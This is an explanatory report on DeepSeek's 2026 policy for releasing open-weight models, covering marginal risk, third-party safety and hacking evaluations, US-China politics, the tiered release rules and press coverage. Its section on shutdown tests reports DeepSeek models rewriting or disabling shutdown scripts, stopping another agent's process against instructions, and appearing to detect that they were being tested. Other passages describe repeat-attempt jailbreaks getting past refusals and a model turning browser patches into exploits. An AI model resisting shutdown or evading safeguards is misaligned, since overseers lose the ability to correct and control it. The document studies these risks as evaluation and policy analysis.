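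If open developers catch up partly by training on closed models' answers, the closed companies' spending on those models also helps their rivals close the gap. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed just over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek.

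That is about 1 per cent of the total, and tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in DeepSeek's pre-training. It could still matter, because DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach R1 to reason and write well. But outsiders can't check the evidence, which is in Anthropic's own records, and nobody has shown how much any DeepSeek model improved as a result. DeepSeek has said it did not deliberately use OpenAI's answers, but that statement covers only the final phase of V3's pre-training, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

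American companies also train on answers from DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek has allowed since R1. Brand and Lambert give Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example.

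## What was known in 2026 about the risks of releasing strong models

Liang's arguments for openness concern money, staff and competition, and don't depend on whether DeepSeek's models can break into a computer network. That ability matters to other people, and by late 2026 the best open models could do some of a skilled hacker's work. Researchers disagree about how much harm this adds, because attackers already had other tools and the same models help people defend networks.

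### Why strong models are harder to release safely

Releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a lasting risk of misuse because the developer can't withdraw published weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute. This hardly matters for a weak model, which nobody can use to do much harm, but the developer of a strong one has to judge in advance how people will use it for years, with software and training methods that may not exist yet.

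A model can improve a great deal after release. Between April and July, DeepSeek made V4-Flash much better at agent work through further training, without changing its design. Anyone with the April weights and enough money could have tried something similar for other purposes.

The refusals trained into a model can be weak protection even if nobody fine-tunes them away. AISI found that V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. In a test by the safety group SaferAI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

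### Marginal risk

It doesn't follow that publishing a strong model does much harm. A criminal who downloads one might have managed just as well without it. The usual way to allow for this is to look at marginal risk, an idea that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out for open models in 2024:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the model − expected harm if it doesn't

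The second term includes everything attackers can already use, such as search engines, ordinary hacking tools, older open models, and closed models whose safeguards they have learned to evade. If a better open model is already available, publishing a weaker one adds almost nothing. If a competitor is about to publish an equally good one, the release gives attackers access only a few weeks or months earlier.

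Comparing each new model with the best open one can also mislead. Suppose the best open model succeeds at some dangerous task 30 per cent of the time, and five developers each release a model that is five points better than the last. Each can truthfully say that its release added little, but the success rate has risen to 55 per cent. This matters for DeepSeek because the policy it published in December uses this comparison.

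Marginal risk is also hard to measure, since nobody can observe the same year with and without a release. Tests of what a model can do are an imperfect substitute. NIST, the American standards agency, is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about how to evaluate "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with AI than without it.

### The shutdown tests

The most widely reported safety test of a DeepSeek model came out on 25 November. DeepSeek had paid Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, to assess the final version of V4-Pro from August. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation, and loss of control.

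In the tests of loss of control, V4-Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 per cent of relevant cases when it ran without extra guardrails, and in 12 per cent with them. Concordia AI's summary gives these percentages without the number of runs, so readers can't tell how much chance affected them. The tests also used situations designed to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often V4-Pro would resist being shut down in ordinary use.

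A second group, Fangcun AI, also based in Beijing, got a similar figure for a different model. It ran 34 evaluations on the October version of V4.1-Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in 39 per cent of tests, the model responded to a warning of imminent shutdown by disabling the software meant to stop it. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent. In another long task, the model stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

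Fangcun's researchers attributed this to the model's drive to finish the job. That explanation is less dramatic than a wish to survive, and it fits the fall to 2 per cent. But a model that removes obstacles to finish its work could still do a lot of damage if it had access to important systems.

Fangcun and Concordia AI both noticed that the models often seemed to detect that they were being tested, so the models may behave differently in normal use. Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance, but could not review or veto its findings. Concordia AI also helped write the risk framework that DeepSeek's December policy draws on. Even so, its findings do not reflect well on DeepSeek.

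Concordia AI also found that V4-Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open model in all five areas, so publishing this version added little marginal risk. For open release, this finding probably matters more than the shutdown figures. V4-Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It showed only limited ability to copy or improve itself.

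Concordia AI also tested V4-Pro's safeguards against jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's refusals. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when the testers adapted their attacks to its answers. Adding guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, depending on the area, but a person who downloads V4-Pro doesn't get those guardrails. The testers used V4-Pro through an API, so their results don't cover a copy that someone has deliberately retrained to be harmful.

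*DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called V4-Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. Concordia AI found the August version much safer than the April version, but the April weights are still in circulation.

### How good open models are at hacking

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, tested V4-Pro soon after its April release. It ran the weights on its own rented processors and gave the model nine sets of problems in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the sets beforehand, and some were not public. It then combined the results with a method borrowed from school examinations, in which each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and

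chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a problem. V4-Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so on a problem that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI put V4-Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of about two months.

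In CAISI's evaluation, V4-Pro solved an estimated 32 per cent of hacking problems drawn from a set of 285 difficult ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, also solved 32 per cent, and GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. So in April an attacker could have got about as much raw hacking ability from a minor closed model, but would have had to deal with OpenAI's safeguards. The evaluation covered ability and cost, and did not test V4-Pro's safeguards. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists no evaluation of a later DeepSeek model.

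AISI tested hacking in more detail, using 70 short tasks with five attempts at each and a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older on the short tasks but did worse on the network, where it had to follow a plan for much longer. The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-protected real one because it had no defenders responding.

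V4-Pro's low price makes these results less reassuring. AISI estimated that a long run on the network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with the better model. The extra attempts will help with a step that V4-Pro sometimes gets right, but not with one it can never do.

By autumn, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had become the open model that worried people most. In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI compared it with closed models on an index of hacking ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models of October scored 171.

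| Evaluation | Open model | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | V4-Pro, April preview | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | V4-Pro, April preview | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | V4-Pro, April preview | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
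| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Some scores on Epoch AI's index rest on only a few tests, but the index is probably a better guide than a developer's own figures. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported in August that GLM-5.3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but that result came from one test of one skill.

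### What the lag gives defenders

A lag of six or seven months between closed and open models is useful only if defenders can use the stronger closed models during that time to find and fix flaws in their own software. If the lag holds, open models should match the hacking ability of April's closed models around October or November 2026, and that of October's closed models by about May 2027.

Developers often publish a security fix before the update reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and exploit it against users who don't yet have the update. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, which gave users some protection.

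In late October, Epoch AI published the results of an offline test of whether an open model, GLM-5.3, could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the model succeeded against six recent versions, at about $1,000 each and without human help. A web page it built could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers did not get the same result with Google's Chrome, but thought a stronger model might.

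Defenders have to worry about more than how many months pass before an open model catches up. They also need to deliver each fix within days, and not every organisation can. Updates for phones and home routers are often slow to arrive. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), the journalist Tom Uren treats the spread of these abilities as a fact to prepare for. In his reading, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand did the same when it issued a warning in June.

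### Whether the harm has appeared

Nathan Lambert, who had bet on open models taking over routine work, made the most direct case that people had exaggerated the danger. In early October he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of a change. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states.

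Lambert's view had some support. In September, the security writer Adrian Sanabria (2026) pointed out in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that most criminals do well enough with flaws that are years old. They have little reason to look for zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model that is very good at finding new flaws adds less harm if attackers already have enough to use.

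Reports of serious flaws in widely used software then came in a rush that people in the industry called "Black October". By 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but said he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive and turbulent period in which the industry changes how it works with software.

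His comparison of the two models may also be slightly off, since Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 a little below Mythos Preview. A quiet September therefore doesn't quite show what an open Mythos would have done. And a month or two is a short time for attacks to happen, let alone be reported. Victims may not discover a break-in for months, and may never learn which model the attacker used.

Black October doesn't prove Lambert wrong either. Defenders also use AI to look for flaws, and a surge in reported flaws partly reflects their success. Axios mentions that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but such agents can run on closed models, so this isn't clear evidence about open weights.

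### What would be lost by keeping models closed

If DeepSeek and its competitors stopped publishing strong models, outsiders would know less about them. Because V4-Pro's weights were public, CAISI could test the model on American machines without asking DeepSeek for permission or sending the company its test questions. CAISI could also check that it was running the model properly by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Epoch AI could let GLM-5.3 attack a browser in a sealed environment. AISI uses published weights in some of its safety research.

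Open models also help defenders. A bank or hospital that wants an AI to look for weaknesses in its network may not want to reveal them to another company. With an open model, it can do the work on its own machines. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek makes this argument in its December policy and adds that the open-source community can build new safety tools.

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI. Registration keeps out many criminals, but it also gives two American companies a say in which hospitals and governments can defend themselves with the best tools. Liang had voiced a similar but more general worry in 2023.

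Some of these benefits don't require immediate release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks so that selected security partners could test it, then published them under the MIT licence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch by publicly warning about open models with hacking skills near the frontier. Both he and Z.ai have a commercial interest in the matter. Two weeks is enough time to find some flaws but very little time to repair them everywhere, so a longer delay would help defenders more. It would also leave time to learn that a model shouldn't be published at all.

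### Washington and Beijing

The American or Chinese government could override Liang's intentions. American export controls already limit which chips DeepSeek can buy, and the next step would be to add the company to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. US suppliers need hard-to-get licences to sell to companies on the list. Reuters reported in June 2026, in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek in 2025 but the Trump administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with China. According to Tom's Hardware, the committee acted after a senior State Department official said that DeepSeek supported Chinese military and intelligence operations.

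CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports no additions to the Entity List, of DeepSeek or anyone else, between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. From 2018 to 2024, the Commerce Department made additions every 35 days on average. The delay therefore reflects trade relations with China more than anything specific to DeepSeek, and it could end as soon as those relations get worse.

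A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology, but it wouldn't ban the company from publishing its models. It might even give Liang more reason to keep them open, since foreign customers wary of dealing with a blacklisted company could still download the weights. Washington can do more to limit who uses the models. In August the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose a side in the AI competition, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). If those plans took effect, some governments might have to give up Chinese models, including free ones.

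TVB News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reported that Beijing has objected to the American sanctions as an abuse of export controls. Beijing has mostly encouraged open release. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem, and state-owned investors supplied more than a quarter of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round. Chinese developers continued to publish strong models through the autumn of 2026.

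That support suits a country whose models are behind, for the same reasons that openness suits a company that is behind. If a Chinese model took the lead, or proved very good at finding flaws in Chinese networks, officials might prefer to keep it in China. They could order DeepSeek not to publish it, and Liang's control of the company's shares would not help him refuse.

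## December 2026: the conditions DeepSeek set for releasing its strongest models

DeepSeek may also withhold a model without a government order, and it has now published its conditions for doing so. On the evening of 3 December 2026, it posted a 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" in the transparency centre on its website. DeepSeek still normally releases open weights, but a model must pass more checks the closer its dangerous capabilities come to the best in the world.

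DeepSeek may have taken the document down soon after publishing it. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) reported on 4 December that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's site, and showed screenshots of the page from both days. The Shanghai news site worked from copies saved by social media users and gave no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews, writing a day or so later, didn't mention the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text or reconsidering the policy. The rest of this section describes the policy as DeepSeek first published it.

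### Separate approval for the weights

DeepSeek begins by saying it "adheres to the open-weight route" and doesn't regard openness in itself as a risk. It gives some familiar reasons, such as speeding up research and letting outsiders inspect a model. It adds that users who run a model themselves keep control of their data, can build their own defences, and depend less on a single provider.

The policy then requires separate risk assessments and approvals for DeepSeek's online service and its downloads. Until now, DeepSeek normally published the models it offered to customers, usually within a day. Under the policy, it could sell a model through its API for months, or indefinitely, without releasing the weights. That would allow it to run a better model than the one it gives away, which Liang reportedly told investors in May it wouldn't do.

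The assessments cover four areas of risk, all of them about harm on a large scale:

- **Cyberattacks:** whether the model could mount large attacks on computer systems.
- **Chemical and biological harm:** whether it makes a weapon easier to design, obtain, release or spread.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway the few who take major decisions.
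- **Loss of control:** whether it could drift from its intended goals until people can no longer steer, change or shut it down. This includes copying or improving itself without help.

Ordinary faults, such as invented facts or biased answers, don't affect how DeepSeek classifies a model.

Before DeepSeek publishes any model, it will test it without the guardrails that run on its servers, because downloaders won't have them. Removing them can change the results a great deal, as it did in Concordia AI's shutdown tests of V4-Pro. But the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the weights will still be there during testing, and a determined attacker would remove those too. None of the detailed reports on the policy mentions a test of a copy retrained to obey harmful requests.

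According to the news site Phoenix, DeepSeek evaluates a model's tendencies and how well its safety measures work, as well as its abilities. For example, Yicai reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for a model on DeepSeek's servers but less reassuring for one that people can download, since fine-tuning can change a model's inclinations much more easily than it can give the model a new skill.

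### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each unreleased model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models that people can use through an API. It does this separately in each risk area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, and a general ranking of the models plays no part. If c is the new model's ability in one area, o the best open model's and f the closed frontier's, the tiers are:

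c < o: L1

o ≤ c < f: L2

c ≥ f: L3

DeepSeek doesn't set numerical limits, so in practice its experts judge where a model belongs. The table gives the conditions for releasing the weights.

| Tier | Position in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Routine safety assessment, including tests without guardrails |
| L2 | Level with or above the best open model, but below the closed frontier | Also analyse the model against the red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
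| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | Also show, in written internal records, a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

L2 and L3 differ mainly in whether release is allowed by default. DeepSeek can publish an L2 model once it has completed the steps, but the wording for L3 prohibits release with one exception. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will not go ahead if it finds the risks unacceptable.

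A phased release could resemble Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3, in which selected security partners got the model two weeks before everyone else. Reducing the risks of a downloadable model is harder, because the download includes only the safeguards built into the weights. DeepSeek could leave dangerous material out of the training data or use further training to remove a dangerous skill. Phoenix lists removing a dangerous ability, pausing the release and switching to another version among DeepSeek's options if too much risk remains. According to Guancha, Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would weaken the hacking skills of their advanced models for similar reasons. Weakening these skills also makes the models less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

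### Red lines and the safety margin

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers intolerable. Unlike the tiers, it doesn't depend on what competitors have released. DeepSeek bases its red-line analysis on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That framework has five red lines across the four risk areas, and describes each risk by the environment in which the model runs, the source of the threat, and the abilities that make the harm possible.

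These dimensions help explain why DeepSeek assesses its two channels separately. Suppose a model can plan most of an attack on a power company. On DeepSeek's servers, the attacker needs an account, has to get past the filters, and may lose access halfway through. With a downloaded copy, the same attacker can work offline for as long as the hardware lasts. The model's abilities are the same, but the environment is more dangerous, and the threat could come from anyone with enough computing power. The download could therefore be much closer to a red line than the API version.

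The framework covers more than the release of weights. Its first version, from July 2025, sorted models into green, yellow and red zones and called for suspending deployment, development or both in the red zone. DeepSeek also plans to test models during training and after major updates. If the safety results are worse than expected, it will look for the cause and may change its training data or methods. The reports describe no point at which it would have to stop training. This leaves a gap, because a model could escape its developers' control before anyone decides whether to publish it.

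For L3 models, the rule amounts to:

safety margin = red line − risk remaining after safety measures

Nobody can measure either quantity as a single number, so the "margin" is an argument about what the model still can't do. Suppose the red line for manipulation were a model able to run a campaign that changes a national election. Tests might find that a new model persuades individuals very well but loses track of a campaign after a few days. That weakness would be the margin, and DeepSeek would have to decide whether better software around the model, or a few months of extra training by someone else, could remove it.

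Leaving a margin below a red line makes sense for open weights because other people can improve a downloaded model with further training, and tests can miss some of its abilities. A model that is just below the line at release could be over it by the following summer.

### One model with three different ratings

An invented example shows how the tiers combine. Suppose DeepSeek could score models out of 100 for dangerous ability in each area, and its newest model had these results:

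| Risk area | Best open model | Closed frontier | DeepSeek's new model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological harm | 50 | 70 | 44 | L1 |
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 66 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 68 | 70 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

The L3 rule determines whether DeepSeek releases a model. ChinaTechNews reports that the rule applies once a model matches the best closed models in even one area. This makes sense because people download the whole model, so DeepSeek can't release its weak biology skills while withholding its persuasive ability.

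Averaging the scores would have hidden the problem. The new model averages about 54, compared with 51 for the open models and 68 for the closed ones, so it would have looked like an ordinary L2.

DeepSeek could still publish the weights if it documented a sufficient margin on manipulation and the ethics committee agreed. It could instead train the model to be less persuasive. If that lowered the manipulation score to 62, the model would be L2 for both manipulation and cyberattacks, and the L2 conditions would apply. In the meantime, DeepSeek could offer the original version online if it passed the separate assessment for online use.

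### A yardstick that moves

DeepSeek could also wait. Suppose an American company releases a closed model that scores 74 for manipulation. DeepSeek's model, still at 70, falls to L2. A few months later a Chinese competitor publishes an open model that scores 71 for manipulation and 68 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's unchanged model is now L1 in every area and needs only the routine assessment.

So unless DeepSeek stays ahead, the tiers delay a release more than they prevent it. Open models follow closed ones so closely that the delay could be less than a year. The standard set by open models can only rise, because no company can take back weights it has published.

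This is reasonable if the only question is how much harm one more release adds. But L1 doesn't require a red-line analysis. If a competitor published a model that had crossed one of DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker model that had also crossed it, and treat the release as routine. Without DeepSeek's release, criminals would often use the competitor's model instead, but a second model may be cheaper to run or easier to retrain, and more developers would be improving the same dangerous skill.

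The tiers also affect DeepSeek most when it succeeds. If its best model leads the open models in any of the four areas, that model is at least L2, and if it matches the best closed models there, it is L3. When DeepSeek's own previous model is the leading open one in an area, every improvement there counts as L2 or higher.

DeepSeek was not in that position in August. Concordia AI found the final V4-Pro weaker than the best open model in every area of risk it tested, which would make it L1. But if DeepSeek cut the American lead as far as Liang hopes, it would probably lead the open models in at least one risk area, and the ethics committee would have to approve its flagship releases. If it closed the gap completely, its promise not to publish certain models without a safety margin would apply to its strongest ones.

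The levels could also overlap at the top. If the best open model overtook the closed ones in some area, a new model could be weaker than that open model but stronger than any closed one, and so fit the descriptions of both L1 and L3. A cautious committee would choose L3, even though people could already download a stronger model.

### Judgement instead of fixed limits

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, so a model's tier can depend on which test the experts trust. A DeepSeek model as capable as GLM-5.3 would be L2 for cyberattacks if they relied on Epoch AI's hacking index, which ranks GLM-5.3 behind the best closed models. It would be L3 if they relied on Z.ai's own test, which ranked GLM-5.3 ahead of two leading American models.

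The closed models are hard to measure too. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their best hacking models, and other closed models may refuse dangerous test questions. If DeepSeek can test only weaker models, or gets many refusals, it will underestimate the frontier. DeepSeek would then be too strict, because its own models would reach L3 sooner.

Fixed numerical limits would be easier for outsiders to check, but tests quickly become too easy for new models, and a developer can train a model to score just below a published limit without making it much safer. Relying on judgement lets experts respond to a danger that no existing test covers. However, it also lets a company in a hurry use experts to justify the answer it wants, and outsiders have little to compare that answer with.

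The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classifies a model as "High" risk in biology and chemistry if the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A competitor's release doesn't change that baseline, but OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

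The two companies also differ on manipulation, which DeepSeek includes and OpenAI dropped from its main tracked categories in that version. OpenAI can rely on account checks and filters because it keeps its strongest models on its own servers, whereas DeepSeek has to consider what happens without those safeguards. OpenAI has also recently acted at an earlier stage, during training. Yicai reports that OpenAI said in November it had paused training an internal model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic, for similar reasons, moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January.

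### What DeepSeek keeps private

DeepSeek will record the safety margin of an L3 model internally, but it does not commit to publishing the full analysis. Outsiders would know that the company considered the margin sufficient, but not how large it was or how the company estimated it.

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how close a model comes to helping someone make a weapon would also show readers where to concentrate their efforts. But DeepSeek could publish a summary without the dangerous details, or let an independent organisation read the whole analysis and report whether it agrees. DeepSeek has already paid Concordia AI for an assessment whose findings it couldn't veto.

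DeepSeek does promise that the model cards for future releases will state the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing. ChinaTechNews notes that organisations subject to the European Union's AI Act may still have to do their own tests before using the weights in high-risk applications. Because the statement comes only with a release, people affected by a decision to keep a model closed might never see the reasons for it.

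Even so, DeepSeek disclosed more in the policy than it had before. In September 2025 Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Outsiders could not learn what it covered or when it took place. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, said that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic regularly published their evaluations, partly because doing so helped them raise money.

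### Who decides

DeepSeek has set up an AI science and technology ethics committee to oversee the policy. The committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee reviews major changes to the policy and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. DeepSeek cannot release the weights of any L2 or L3 model without the committee's approval.

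The committee can invite outside experts when it sees a need, but none has a guaranteed seat. Its members are DeepSeek employees, some from teams that will want their work released. DeepSeek tries to limit this conflict of interest by keeping safety evaluators and release managers in separate parts of the organisation, which should make it harder for a release manager to soften a bad result. The separation doesn't protect the committee from Liang, the head of the company, and it is unclear from the press accounts who appoints the members or whether he can overrule them.

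DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework, and no outsider enforces it. Yicai doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. But an internal committee has some advantages over a regulator, because it can see unreleased models and failed experiments and can act in days. Employees can also cite DeepSeek's published rules if a manager wants to skip a step.

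The conflict of interest is also less simple for DeepSeek than for a company with closed models, which usually loses money by delaying a launch. Under the policy, DeepSeek withholds models at the closed frontier by default, and those are also the models it could charge most for if nobody else could host them. If DeepSeek keeps such a model on its API without publishing the safety analysis, customers won't be able to tell whether it did so because the committee was worried about weapons or because the finance department was worried about margins.

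The policy gives DeepSeek a respectable reason to close its best models just as closing them becomes profitable. It may still be sincere. DeepSeek published it about a week after Concordia AI's unflattering report, but a 12-page system of tiers and committees would normally take longer than that to prepare.

### How the press reported it

Many developers reacted to the document by asking whether DeepSeek was about to stop releasing open models. News organisations gave very different answers. At one extreme, the Turkish edition of Euronews stated in the headline of *DeepSeek'i de panik sardı* (2026) that the company would not open its most advanced models, but mentioned only "limits" on the strategy in the summary.

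In Pakistan, *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears* (Faisal, 2026) kept the "may" but called the policy a major reversal. The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026) was more restrained. The Russian outlets Argumenty i Fakty, RB.ru and BFM.ru also disagreed with one another. The table compares the headlines, with the foreign-language ones translated.

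| Outlet | Headline or its main claim | Fit with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Euronews, Turkish edition | It will not open its most advanced models | Wrong: turns a conditional rule into a ban |
| BFM.ru | DeepSeek will limit the release of its open-source models | Too broad: L1 models have no new limit |
| The News International | DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models | Fair, but without the conditions |
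| Faisal | DeepSeek may stop open-sourcing its most powerful models | Possible for L3 models |
| Argumenty i Fakty | Has DeepSeek changed its mind about being open? | The policy's opening answers no |
| RB.ru | It will limit access to powerful models if it finds they are ready to help with cyberattacks | Keeps a condition, but names one risk of four |
| IT Home | It may set a threshold for open-sourcing stronger future models | Good, though slightly too tentative |
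| Guancha | DeepSeek spells out for the first time when it won't open-source | Good |
| TechNode | DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights | Good |
| ChinaTechNews | DeepSeek isn't ditching open source, just making its smartest models pass safety tests first | Right about the commitment, too relaxed about L3 |

The text supports the outlets that reported conditions. DeepSeek states its commitment to open weights at the start and allows for publication at every tier. But describing the conditions as "just" safety tests understates the change, because an L3 model stays closed unless DeepSeek can justify an exception. Euronews was right that the default is closed, but wrong to present that as the outcome for every advanced model. In July, DonanımHaber had made the opposite mistake when it told Turkish readers that the top models would stay open.

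Faisal also treats the four areas of risk as red lines, which suggests that any ability in those areas could bar a release. But DeepSeek first compares a model's ability with that of other models, then assesses how close the remaining risk comes to an intolerable level.

Three of the headlines refer to DeepSeek's "most advanced", "most powerful" or "most capable" models, but the criterion isn't quite overall capability. DeepSeek's best model could be excellent at mathematics and translation and still be L1 if other open models were better at everything dangerous. A much smaller model could be L3 if DeepSeek had trained it specifically for hacking.

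Argumenty i Fakty warned ordinary users that DeepSeek might offer fewer free "smart" models. The policy mainly affects people who download the models and companies that host them. Users of the free chat app have less reason to worry, because DeepSeek could put an L3 model there while keeping its weights private.
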